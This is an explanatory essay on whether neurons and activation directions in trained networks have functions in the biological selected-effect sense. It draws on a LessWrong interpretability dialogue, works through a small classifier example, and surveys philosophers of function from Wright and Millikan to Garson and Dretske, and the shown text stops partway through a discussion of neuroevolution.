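# Do the parts of a trained neural network have functions?

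## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by correcting the model on examples. Nobody designs the inside of a trained network by hand, so researchers examine it afterwards. They tend to describe its parts the way anatomists describe organs, saying that one piece detects curves and another detects dogs. In biology this way of speaking has a fairly clear basis. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound, and on a widely held view only pumping is its function, because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts. It is much less clear whether a piece of a trained network can have a function in that sense.

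In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 April 2025, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen asked how a state inside a network could be wrong about the world (johnswentworth and Petersen, 2025). ("Interp" is short for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.) Petersen recounted a standard account of function, which he credited above all to the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan. On this account, hearts exist because pumping blood helped ancestral creatures survive, whereas their "thump-thump" is a by-product because it doesn't explain why they exist. Wentworth applied this idea to networks by comparing training with evolution. Evolution optimised the heart to pump blood, and that remains its purpose even when a particular heart stops. Similarly, training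 might have optimised an activation vector, a pattern of activity across many neurons, to fire exactly when horses are present. Its purpose would then be to indicate horses, even when a cow at night sets it off. Wentworth offered this as one way to tackle the problem, not necessarily the right one.

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* doubted that networks contain any components like that, and asked whether there is "any optimization pressure on any particular subcomponent". The commenter argued that object recognition could be perfect with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as there were enough of them, neatly arranged.

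The question matters in practice to interpretability researchers because they label parts of a network by what those parts appear to be for. Someone who finds a vector that responds to pictures of horses labels it "horse" and uses the label to predict how it will respond to pictures nobody has tried yet. Suppose the vector also responds to a cow at night. If its function is to indicate horses, this response is a malfunction and the label is still correct. If it has no function, there is no standard by which the response is wrong, and "horse" is just an incomplete description of what the vector responds to. Wentworth advised looking at the selection pressures in training as well as at correlations in the finished network, but this helps only if training exerts pressure on something as small as one vector.

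"Function" here means purpose, as it does in the dialogue, but the literature on networks often uses the word in its mathematical sense, for a rule that assigns one output to each input. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) defines a neural network as a function $f_\theta$ whose parameters $\theta$ training adjusts until $f_\theta(\mathbf{x})$ gives the desired output for an input $\mathbf{x}$. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) calls a network a "tunable non-linear function". Every neuron computes a function in this sense, and it can't do so badly, because the rule is whatever the neuron does. But a part can fail at its purpose and still have that purpose, as a heart that fails to pump blood is still for pumping it.

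### A classifier with three neurons

A very small image classifier is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its input is a grey picture of 8 by 8 pixels, which amounts to 64 brightness values $x_1, \dots, x_{64}$, and its output is a probability that the picture shows a horse. Between input and output sit three neurons. Each neuron multiplies every pixel by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the results together with one constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice of activation function replaces negative sums with zero:

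$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_{ji}\,x_i\Big)$$

The number $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on that picture. Neurons that work side by side on the same input form a layer. The last layer, the readout, combines the three activations into a score $s$ and squeezes the score into a probability $p$:

$$s = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + v_3h_3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

That makes 198 adjustable numbers in all. Large networks have billions, in many layers, but they too consist of simple operations like these. "Neuron" here means only the formula above. The name dates from the 1950s and comes from attempts to model biological neurons, but *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* notes that findings in neurobiology have since overturned the analogy.

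Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. If $p$ is the probability the network assigns to "horse", a common choice is $-\ln p$ for a picture of a horse and $-\ln(1-p)$ for any other picture, so that a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose a picture of a horse produces the activations 2, 0 and 1, and the readout weights are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The score is then 0.5, the probability about 0.62 and the loss about 0.47.

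Gradient descent now computes how steeply the loss would change if each weight alone changed a little, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a readout weight, the slope is $(p-y)\,h_j$, where $y$ is 1 for a horse and 0 otherwise. The three slopes are about −0.76, 0 and −0.38. With a step size of 0.1, the readout weights become roughly 0.58, 1 and −0.46, which raises the probability to 0.67 and lowers the loss to 0.41. The neurons' own weights change in the same step and by the same principle, but these figures leave out their effect. Training repeats such steps a very large number of times on many pictures.

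The activations 2, 0 and 1 are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional activation space, and every picture has a point in that space. A direction in the space is a fixed mixture of neurons, for instance equal amounts of the first and the third, and a picture's position along it is a weighted sum of its activations. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. Wentworth's horse vector is a direction, usually in a space with thousands of axes. In this dispute, the parts of a network include neurons, directions and any larger piece to which someone might ascribe a function, such as a circuit, a group of connected neurons or directions that together carry out some step of the computation.

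### Three claims in one objection

The comment consists of a question and an example, and the commenter left the conclusion for readers to draw. Spelled out, it contains three claims:

1. Training puts no pressure on individual parts.
2. A whole network can be accurate although no part of it is tuned to the target, that is, although no part responds to horses and to little else.
3. Therefore the parts have no functions.

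These need different evidence, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

The claim about pressure concerns how training works, so the relevant evidence is the arithmetic of gradient descent and experiments that interfere with a part during training and observe what happens to it. In the worked step above, gradient descent changed the readout weights of the first and third neurons by different amounts and left the second neuron's unchanged, because that neuron was silent on that picture. This complicates the claim a little, since it shows that gradient descent does treat parts individually in a limited sense. But a direction or a circuit involves many weights, and each weight changes because of its own slope, so a step need not preserve or build up the larger piece because of what that piece does. Another commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part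 I)* made the related point that selection pressures apply to the network as a whole and not necessarily always to its components.

Theory also suggests that a task may not fully determine what each neuron does. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that in linear networks, which lack activation functions, many configurations solve the same task, and some changes to individual neurons leave the overall computation the same. The simplest such change is rescaling. If we double everything that feeds the first neuron in the small classifier, so that its activation on the horse picture goes from 2 to 4, and halve its readout weight from 0.5 to 0.25, the score stays the same on every picture. Rescaling doesn't threaten the idea that the neuron has a function, since it still responds to the same things. Rotation is a more serious problem because it blends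 the activations of several neurons and lets the next layer undo the blending. A neuron that used to respond to horses then responds to a mixture, with no loss of accuracy. Where a network permits this, a loss that measures only errors doesn't steer gradient descent toward the horse neuron rather than the mixture.

Real networks may not allow this free rotation, since an activation function between the layers generally blocks it. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* also reports that the slack in the linear network disappears under weight regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and that constraints borrowed from biology are beginning to determine how single neurons behave. So the claim about pressure may well be true of some networks and false of others, depending on what training penalises or rules out besides errors.

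One example is enough to show that a network can be accurate without tuned parts. Suppose one neuron responds to horses, cows at night and submarines, a second to horses, submarines and tarantula legs, and a third to horses, cows at night and tarantula legs. Each neuron outputs 1 when it responds and 0 otherwise. A horse then produces a total of 3 and each of the other things a total of 2, so a readout with a threshold of 2.5 correctly separates horses from the other three, even though none of the neurons responds only to horses. The commenter was right that this is possible. Whether trained networks work this way is an empirical question, which researchers can approach by showing a network a very wide range of images and recording what each part responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) takes the view that artificial and biological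 networks compute through the coordinated activity of populations of units. That fits the commenter's view, but it does not imply that individual units respond to things as unrelated as submarines and tarantula legs.

The absence of tuning can hold for every neuron and for all the parts in earlier layers, but it cannot hold for every direction in the layer just before the readout. The sum of the three activations defines a direction in activation space, and horses score higher along it than anything else. Any accurate classifier whose readout takes a weighted sum contains such a direction, because the readout score measures how far along it a picture lies.

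The remaining conclusion, that the parts have no functions, does not follow from the possibility of accuracy without tuned parts. In the example, only the second neuron stays silent for cows at night. Without it, a horse and a cow at night both produce a total of 2, so no threshold can separate them. The neuron is not tuned to horses, but an obvious candidate for its function is to keep cows at night from being mistaken for horses. Organs have many parts like this. A heart valve, for example, does not pump, but its function is to stop blood from flowing back. Concluding that untuned parts have no functions requires the further premise that a part can have a function only if it responds to the very thing that the whole recognises. The commenter gave no argument for that premise, and the valve is a good reason to doubt its biological counterpart.

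An argument from the absence of pressure would be stronger, but it depends on the premise that functions come from selection. Some philosophers reject that premise and hold that a part's function depends on what it contributes now. The argument also requires a reason why pressure on the whole would not reach the parts, since natural selection acts on whole animals and their hearts still have functions.

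Something Wentworth said earlier could supply such a reason. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, johnswentworth, Kumar and Petersen (July 2024) discussed a person who spends decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere. Wentworth held that the purpose of fitting together belongs to the pile and not to the individual pieces. Later in the dialogue, he proposed that a thing has a purpose if its shortest description presents it as the result of maximising some objective. He thought the full set of weights of a network trained to play Go would very likely pass this test. By that test, a network as a whole could have a purpose even if none of its neurons had one. But the test leaves open whether a single neuron or direction, described separately, would also pass, so it does not yet support the conclusion that parts have no functions.

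Evidence on that conclusion would have to go beyond what a part responds to. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* separates a unit's receptive field, which is how the unit transforms its inputs, from its projective field, which is its influence on later processing. The second neuron's receptive field shows only that it responds to a mix of horses, submarines and tarantula legs. Its job can be identified only from its effect on the readout, and the standard way to find that effect is ablation, which means silencing the neuron and seeing which pictures the network now gets wrong. Ablation shows what the neuron contributes to the finished network, but not whether the neuron is there because of that contribution. On Petersen's account of the heart, being there for that reason is what would make the contribution a function.

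## What makes something the function of a part in biology?

Petersen's account of the heart is an example of the selected-effect theory, on which a part's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier parts of the same type. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the first developed defence of the idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if:

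1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

For the heart, circulating blood meets both conditions and the thump meets only the first.

The formula has two faults. A heart in cardiac arrest doesn't circulate blood, so on a strict reading it no longer has that function, but we want to say that it still has the function and is failing to perform it. The words "there because" also cover too many cases. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. Electricity runs through him because he is gripping the pole, and he is gripping it because electricity runs through him, so the formula gives his grip the function of letting electricity through. Wright later accepted this and added that the consequence must be beneficial.

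Ruth Garrett Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) dealt with both faults by defining a part's function by what its ancestors did. For Millikan, a thing has a function if it is a copy, in a broad sense, of earlier things that performed that function, and if it exists partly because they performed it. Under Neander's definition, which she wrote for physiology, a part's function is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused the genes behind the part to be selected. The man's grip is not a copy of earlier grips that persisted by conducting electricity, so it has no function under either definition.

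In 2021, Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, combined the main definitions into one so that they could criticise it. In slightly simplified form, a version of a trait has an effect as its function if:

- ancestral populations contained more than one version of the trait;
- individuals with this version were more likely to produce the effect than individuals with another version;
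- producing the effect gave some of them more offspring than they would have had with one of the other versions around at the time; and
- the trait is as common as it is now partly because of that advantage.

These conditions separate the heart's pumping from its thumping. Suppose some ancestral animals had stronger hearts than others, and the stronger hearts were also louder. Animals with louder hearts would have left more offspring, but only because their blood circulated better. A strong heart that made no noise would have served them just as well. So pumping meets the condition about offspring, but thumping doesn't.

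A part can malfunction because every condition for having a function concerns the part's ancestors. A heart that has stopped still descends from hearts that spread because they pumped, so pumping is still its function. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) holds that a theory of function should make sense of malfunction, separate functions from lucky accidents such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, and show how a function can explain why a trait exists. The pumping that explains why a present heart exists was done by earlier hearts, so no effect has to bring about its own cause.

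The conditions also show how selection on a whole can affect its parts, which the LessWrong commenter's objection left open. Natural selection depends on the reproduction of whole animals and cannot select hearts separately. It affected hearts because animals differed in their hearts and those differences changed how many offspring they had. If all hearts had always been alike, selection could not have favoured one kind over another, even though every animal needed a heart.

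### What a part contributes now

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins argued that biologists ascribe functions to explain how a complex system does something. They break the system's capacity down into simpler capacities and assign these to its parts. For instance, the body can deliver oxygen to its tissues because the lungs load oxygen into the blood, the vessels carry the blood around and the heart keeps it moving. On this account, pumping is the heart's function relative to that capacity, whether or not hearts arose by natural selection.

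This causal-role account fits much of ordinary biology. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, recall that William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin. They suggest that if functions are selected effects, Harvey was merely lucky that the heart's present effect was also the one selection had favoured. I don't think this is much of a problem for the selected-effect theory.

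People could identify water long before anyone knew it was H2O, and Harvey could likewise identify the heart's function without knowing what makes it a function. New mutations are a harder problem for the selected-effect theory. Suppose a mutation lets a single bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. The theory implies that the new enzyme has no function in that bacterium but has one in its descendants, although the enzyme does the same thing in both.

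The causal-role account has the opposite problem of counting too many effects as functions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of neurons, which produce both heat and electrical signals, though only signalling looks like a function. Cummins can exclude some such effects by requiring them to help explain a capacity of the system, but investigators choose which capacity to explain. The heart's sound helps explain how a doctor with a stethoscope can detect a leaking valve, so the sound has a function relative to that capacity.

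Malfunction is the more serious problem for the causal-role account. In a later paper, Garson considers a kneecap so badly crushed that the knee can no longer extend. If a part's function is just the activity that its structure makes possible, the crushed kneecap isn't malfunctioning, because its changed structure now supports different activities. A defender of causal roles could reply that the kneecap contributes less than kneecaps typically do. But that standard comes from outside the system and depends on what is common. If a disease crippled most knees, a crippled knee would be typical and would no longer count as a failure.

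Many selected-effect theorists, including Garson, also accept causal-role functions and hold that biologists use the two notions in different contexts. It is then important to track which notion a piece of evidence supports. Ablation, for example, is evidence of a causal role.

### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

The difference between pumping and thumping rests on the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", which the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He used the example of a toy in which balls of several sizes start at the top and fall through holes that get smaller at each level. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All balls of one size have the same colour, and the smallest are green. There is selection of both small balls and green balls, because they are the same balls, but there is selection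 for smallness only. Being small is what gets a ball through the holes, and a small ball painted red would fall through just as easily.

Examining the balls at the bottom cannot show whether they were selected for size or for colour, because they are all both small and green. Finding out requires either knowing how the holes work or running an experiment that separates colour from size. A part's selected-effect function depends on which property selection is for, so the part's survival and present effects are not enough to establish its function.

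Some features, like the green of the balls, came along with something else. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) called them spandrels, after the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. A dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were there for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin were criticising biologists who divide an organism into traits and look for an adaptive story about each one. One of their examples was the human chin, which may result simply from two regions of the jaw growing at different rates. If so, it is a mistake to ask what the chin is for, because selection never acted on it as a separate trait.

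A feature can also acquire a use that played no part in its origin. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba (1982) named such features exaptations. In the history they favoured, feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them fly. Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for what selection had shaped a feature to do, and called the later use an "effect". But once feathers help an animal fly, selection can start to favour feathers that are better for flight, and flight then becomes a selected effect of the improved feathers.

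Vestiges pose the reverse problem, since they have lost their old use. An emu's small wings descend from forelimbs that spread partly because they were good for flying, so a theory that counts a trait's whole history would make flight the function of the emu's wings. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) avoided this by counting only recent history. On his "modern history" view, a function is an effect that explains why selection has recently maintained the trait. On this view, flight is not the function of an emu's wings, or of a penguin's flippers, which are now useful for swimming. Paul Griffiths suggested that the recent period should be long enough that the trait would have begun to regress if it had contributed nothing.

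This solution creates a smaller problem. As Schwartz points out in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, a trait may have had no recent rivals for selection to favour it over. This often matters less than it seems, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. For cases where no variation arises, Schwartz proposed that a trait keeps its function as long as it stays useful. That is sensible, but it makes whether a part still has a function depend on what the part contributes now, as the causal-role account already did.

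### How much of the human genome has a function?

The choice between the two accounts can greatly change a scientific result. In 2012 the ENCODE (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) project, a large consortium that catalogued activity across the human genome, reported that it could assign biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. This startled many biologists, who had long thought that most human DNA was "junk" with no use to the organism. Under ENCODE's generous standard, a stretch of DNA counted if, in at least one type of cell, it took part in at least one biochemical event of certain kinds, such as being copied into RNA or bound by a regulatory protein.

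Dan Graur and colleagues (2013) replied that ENCODE's 80% figure conflicted with the evidence from evolution. Mutations occur throughout the genome. When one damages a stretch of DNA that matters to the organism, its carriers leave fewer offspring, so the mutation tends to disappear and the stretch changes unusually slowly. Biologists can find such stretches by comparing genomes, and the estimates Graur and colleagues cited put them at less than 10% of the human genome. If 80% has a function and selection preserves only 10%, the other 70% must keep its function while mutations accumulate in it unchecked. They considered this absurd, and thought ENCODE had gone wrong chiefly by using a causal-role definition of function and applying it inconsistently.

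W. Ford Doolittle (2013) made a related criticism by asking what would happen if researchers ran the same tests on other species. Some lungfish have genomes many times larger than ours, while a pufferfish has a much smaller one. If the tests found far more "functional elements" in a lungfish than in a human, it would be more plausible that large genomes contain more DNA for proteins to bind to than that lungfish need far more regulation than people do. Garson cites Doolittle's paper as showing how biologists conflate two senses of "function" when they estimate how much of the genome is functional.

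ENCODE's count of functional DNA and its critics' count differ by about two billion letters, in a genome of roughly three billion. ENCODE counted the stretches where there is biochemical activity, while its critics counted those that selection has preserved, so the difference doesn't come from a mistake about the chemistry. Cummins's account, applied strictly, would presumably give a third number, because it would exclude stretches where a protein binds but changes nothing else, and so contributes to no capacity of the cell. The evolutionary count can miss DNA that matters only as a spacer, because its exact letters are free to change.

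A record of only what a network's neurons respond to is much like ENCODE's catalogue of places where something happens.

### When the history of selection is untidy

The selected-effect theory is usually harder to apply than the example of the heart suggests. One reason is that genes don't correspond one to one with traits. Many genes help to build a heart, and a single gene often affects several traits. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. The variant is common in regions with a history of malaria because of this protection, and the disease is a side effect. When a gene has many effects, selection acts on their combined result, so it takes extra work to find out which effects the gene was selected for.

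Selection also comes in degrees, as the philosopher John Matthewson argued in 2020. Nostril hairs keep particles out of the airways, and people without them would probably have somewhat more infections. People whose cells can't move chloride ions properly have cystic fibrosis, which does far more damage. Selection has favoured working chloride channels much more strongly than nostril hairs, yet biologists normally say that a trait either has a function or lacks it. Matthewson considered setting a threshold of selection above which an effect counts as a function, but he could find no biological reason to choose one threshold over another. He preferred to accept that functions come in degrees too.

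In 2023 the philosopher Justine Kingsbury defended the simpler answer that any amount of selection is enough. The obvious objection is that this counts far too many effects as functions. For example, an unusual heartbeat may once have alerted somebody to an illness and so helped a few ancestors survive, which would make even the heart's sound a function. Kingsbury accepts that there may be many more functions than we usually notice, but she argues that most of the standard examples of accidental effects still don't count as functions. Holding up glasses is not a function of noses, because there were never noseless people who left fewer descendants because they had nowhere to rest their glasses. Stopping bullets is not a function of a Bible in a soldier's breast pocket either, even if it stops one, unless carrying a Bible becomes a tradition passed down in the family.

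Her answer keeps functions objective, but it also makes it easy for a trait to have one. Christie and colleagues note that a trait in a small population can spread mainly by luck, with only slight help from something it does. The most permissive definitions count that effect as a function, even though luck explains nearly all of the trait's success. Such a function explains very little about why the part is there, and explaining that was supposed to be the theory's main attraction.

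Christie and colleagues aim their main criticism at that attraction. They argue that selected effects explain a trait well only when it is consistently better than its rivals, and that in many real cases it isn't. In the Gouldian finch, red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed birds out of nesting holes, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising their young. As red-headed birds become more common, they fight one another more often and do worse. Wild populations settle at around three black-headed birds to one red-headed bird. Under the theory, red-headed birds' aggression has the function of defeating rivals for nesting holes. But that doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds are aggressive, which depends on the balance between the two types. And if a population began with only red-headed birds and a few black-headed ones then invaded, the aggressive birds would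 do worse than their rivals until the population reached that balance. Aggression would then have no selected-effect function, even though natural selection had set how common it was.

Varying environments cause a similar problem. Christie and colleagues give the example of an organism whose relative reproductive output is 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, with both equally likely. A more cautious type manages 0.71 every year. Its average is lower, 0.71 against 0.75, but reproduction multiplies from year to year. Over one good and one bad year, the cautious type's output is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.504, while its rival's is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The cautious type therefore slowly outcompetes its rival. An explanation that mentions only the bad years, when caution helped, leaves out the good years, when it reduced reproduction.

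Kingsbury replies that Christie and colleagues have changed the question. They ask why a trait has a certain frequency in a population, whereas Millikan and Neander wanted to know why a particular individual has it. A particular finch is aggressive partly because its ancestors won their nesting holes by being aggressive. Similarly, some annual plants have seeds that germinate over several years, and a particular plant has this trait partly because it let the plant's ancestors keep reproducing through droughts. Kingsbury concedes that these explanations are partial, but so are most causal explanations.

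The reply works for cautious plants and for finches whose aggression was at some stage an advantage. It doesn't obviously help with the population that began all red-headed, where aggressive birds would always have done better as black-headed ones. It also invites a question Dewey raises in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*: if selected effects are one of several factors needed to explain how common a trait is, why single them out as functions? A reasonable answer is that only selected effects provide a standard of success. Droughts help explain why a plant staggers its seeds, but no drought could count as malfunctioning.

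The criticism is hardest to answer for parts that adapt to one another. Christie and colleagues' main example is communication, where sending a signal brings no advantage unless a receiver responds to it, and responding brings none unless the signal is reliable. Sender and receiver are each part of the other's environment, so each one's environment keeps changing as the other evolves. Christie and colleagues point out that such systems also exist inside a single organism, for instance in gene regulation.

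### Tests for a selected-effect function

Biologists usually apply the theory to traits that organisms inherit, but some philosophers extend it to other kinds of selection, including learning. In terms general enough for either, a part has an effect as its selected-effect function if it passes these tests:

1. The part is a real unit with a history. One can follow it, or the line of copies that it belongs to, through the process that produced it.
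2. There were alternatives. The process could have kept or produced something else in the part's place.
3. The part made a difference to the effect, which would have been weaker or rarer with one of the alternatives.
4. The effect itself made the part more likely to persist or spread, and did not merely accompany whatever did.
5. The part is there now, at least in part, because of that advantage, and the advantage is recent enough to explain why the part has not decayed.

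## Is training the kind of process that can give parts functions?

Natural selection works on populations, in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, overwriting its weights with slightly different ones at each step, and nothing in the network has offspring. If a part must be a copy of earlier parts to have a function, as Millikan's definition requires, then training can't give it one directly.

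Some selected-effect theorists have dropped the requirement of copying to account for learning, for reasons unrelated to AI. People who read English have a small brain area that responds more to strings of letters that obey English spelling rules. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced this area, but neuroscientists still tend to think its function is to recognise written words. If so, a process within a single lifetime must be able to create functions.

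### Retention instead of reproduction

Garson proposes that a part's function is whatever it did that made it reproduce more, or last longer, than other members of its population. His main example is competition between synapses, the connections that neurons form with each other and with muscle. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later only one still does, because the synapses compete for the fibre and the losers withdraw. The winning synapse has no offspring, but it outlasted its rivals because of something it did, and on his proposal that is its function.

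A 1960s experiment on kittens shows how to tell competition between synapses from disuse. When the experimenters covered one eye from birth, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, even after the cover came off. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because kittens that could see with neither eye kept roughly the normal proportion of neurons responding to both. So the activity of the open eye's synapses must have driven out the covered eye's. On Garson's account, the surviving synapses have the function of carrying visual information to the rest of the brain, because doing so explains why they survived.

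Garson argues that competition between synapses accounts for accidents, malfunction and the existence of a part just as well as natural selection does, so he sees no principled reason to require copying. His argument doesn't depend on a resemblance between synapses and animals.

Millikan suggests instead that learned connections could derive their functions from an evolved ability to learn, just as a chameleon's new pattern derives its function from an evolved mechanism for camouflage. The pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon even if it matches a background that none of its ancestors ever encountered. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, reply with the case of addiction. Some drugs release dopamine directly and so reinforce drug-seeking, without any of the benefits for which the brain's reward system evolved. The learned behaviour seems to have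 the function of obtaining the drug, and natural selection can't have supplied that function. If Garson and Papineau are right, learning can create functions that conflict with the purpose of the learning mechanism. Training might do the same, so some functions of a network's parts might not derive from what its designers wanted.

On this view, far too many things could have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not their function. Garson answers that the rocks don't form a population, because how fast one erodes doesn't affect the others. Neander then asked about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson replied with a measure called linkage, the share of all possible pairs that affect each other's chances of lasting. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. For the synapses on a muscle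 fibre, it is close to 1, because the success of one means the failure of all the rest. Garson allows that the piled rocks have, at best, a very low degree of function.

The result therefore depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the population. A rough estimate puts the linkage of the neurons in one region of the hippocampus at only 0.08, well below that of the rocks. Garson accepts this figure but says the relevant population is only the handful of synapses competing for the same target.

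He also excludes much ordinary learning. Under Hebb's rule, a synapse grows stronger when the neuron on one side of it repeatedly helps to activate the neuron on the other. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, calls this construction rather than selection, and holds that it can at most amplify existing functions. Without some such restriction, anything that perpetuates itself would have a function, including the man's grip on the electrified pole. Synapses that strengthen with use also perpetuate themselves, and Garson worries that even the pathways behind an epileptic seizure would then have the function of producing seizures.

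### Feedback without rivals

Other philosophers do not require a population. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske discussed a jay that eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids monarchs. Some state in the jay's brain already occurred when it saw a butterfly with those markings. Learning then connected this state to avoidance because of what the state indicated. Dretske called this recruitment, and held that it gives the state the function of indicating that same thing. Garson objects that Dretske never clearly defined recruitment or identified a mechanism for it, and proposes competition between synapses as the mechanism.

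Gradient descent is another candidate. Suppose one neuron in the small classifier happens, because of its random starting weights, to respond more strongly to horses than to other pictures. Pictures of horses raise its readout weight a lot and other pictures lower it a little, so the weight grows. The neuron gains influence over the answer because of what it already indicated, which is very close to Dretske's story about the jay. The story fits the neuron's incoming weights less well. Training changes these at the same time, so the process that is supposed to recruit the neuron also partly determines what it indicates.

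Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) treats learning from feedback, like natural selection, as a process that can give a system functions. For Shea, an outcome can be a function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if some process has stabilised it because of its consequences. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive, and it need not eliminate competing variants.

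Supervised training is a very clear case of learning from feedback. But the functions Shea describes belong primarily to a whole system, such as a classifier whose function is to tell horses from other things. Parts matter because they help explain how the system does this. That would be enough to say what a neuron contributes to the network's function, as a valve contributes to pumping, but not to show that the neuron is there because of its contribution.

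### What is the population, and what does training keep?

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), apply the selected-effect theory to large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They call training a form of artificial selection, in which weight configurations that reduce prediction error are "more likely to be retained". On their view, a configuration's function depends on its role in reducing that error. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), also appeal to training history to argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world. Patrick Butlin, in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), ties what a model can represent to the tasks it performs, and is more sceptical about models that perform only linguistic tasks.

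"Retained" only loosely describes what happens to a configuration of weights, because gradient descent replaces each configuration with a slightly different one at the next step. The sequence looks more like a single organism growing than a population evolving. "Retained" fits better towards the end of a successful run, when the slopes are close to zero. The weights then stay roughly where they are, and if something displaces them a little, later steps tend to push them back.

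Rivals are also hard to find in training. The weights have only one configuration at any moment, and the alternatives are settings they could have had. The slope of the loss depends on the loss at neighbouring settings, but no network ever has those settings, so they can't compete with the actual one in the way that synapses compete for a muscle fibre.

The neurons inside a network are a more promising population. They exist at the same time, and they affect one another because they share a single error. In the small classifier, the picture of a horse produced a probability of 0.62, and the slope for the third neuron's readout weight was about −0.38. If someone silences the first neuron, as the experimenters did with the kittens' eyes, the probability drops to 0.38 and the slope for the third neuron becomes −0.62. So the first neuron's activity weakens the push on the third neuron's readout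 weight. Two neurons that are never active on the same picture don't affect each other in this way. The linkage between neurons is therefore a matter of degree, and could be high in one group and low in another.

Even where neurons interact, plain gradient descent doesn't force any of them out, because a weight that doesn't affect the loss has no gradient and stays where it is. Weight regularisation changes this by shrinking every weight towards zero unless the gradient from the error offsets it. On its own, the common penalty on squared weights acts like the waves on the beach, since each weight shrinks at a rate that depends only on its own size. Combined with a shared error, it comes closer to competition. If another neuron already does a neuron's work, the error gradient on that neuron's weights is smaller, so they keep shrinking.

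Garson explains that some computational models of the cortex hold the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant, so one input can strengthen only if others weaken. Gradient descent doesn't have this constraint unless someone adds it.

Training is cumulative, since each step starts from the result of all the earlier ones. In this respect it is much more like natural selection than the erosion of rocks is. Garson and Papineau point out that natural selection usually builds complex organs by adding improvements to earlier improvements, whereas waves sort rocks only once. They don't make this a strict condition for having a function. Dark wings spread among peppered moths in industrial Manchester through what looks like a fairly simple episode of selection, and many would still say that the wings have the function of camouflage.

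Only the weights last through all these steps. A pattern of activity appears when the network receives an input and is gone when the next one arrives. If a direction in activation space has a function, it must be because training kept or built up the weights that produce activity along it.

### Steering and selecting

Gradient descent also seems to lack the blind trial and error that is central to Darwin's theory. It works out the downhill direction before changing the network, so it never tries a change and discards it. On this view, training directs the changes to a network, and calling it selection is only a metaphor.

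Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutations are random and weight updates are not, but they don't think this matters to function-based theories of representation. They say that in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. But a goal for the whole process isn't enough for the selected-effect theory, which says that a part is there as a result of its own effects. Garson's work on the brain provides a better argument that randomness doesn't matter. He notes that competition between synapses doesn't require the initial synapses to form at random. Neural activity could direct the growth of new synapses, and competition could then eliminate some of them. If that would still be selection, then the problem with gradient descent is that it lacks competition, not that it lacks randomness.

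A mathematical result makes the gap between steering and selecting look smaller still. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a very simple kind of evolution in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. The procedure never calculates the slope of the loss. It starts with one network and adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the loss goes down, it keeps the change. If the loss goes up by an amount $\Delta L$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, where a larger $\beta$ means less tolerance for harmful mutations. Otherwise it restores the old weights. It then repeats these steps.

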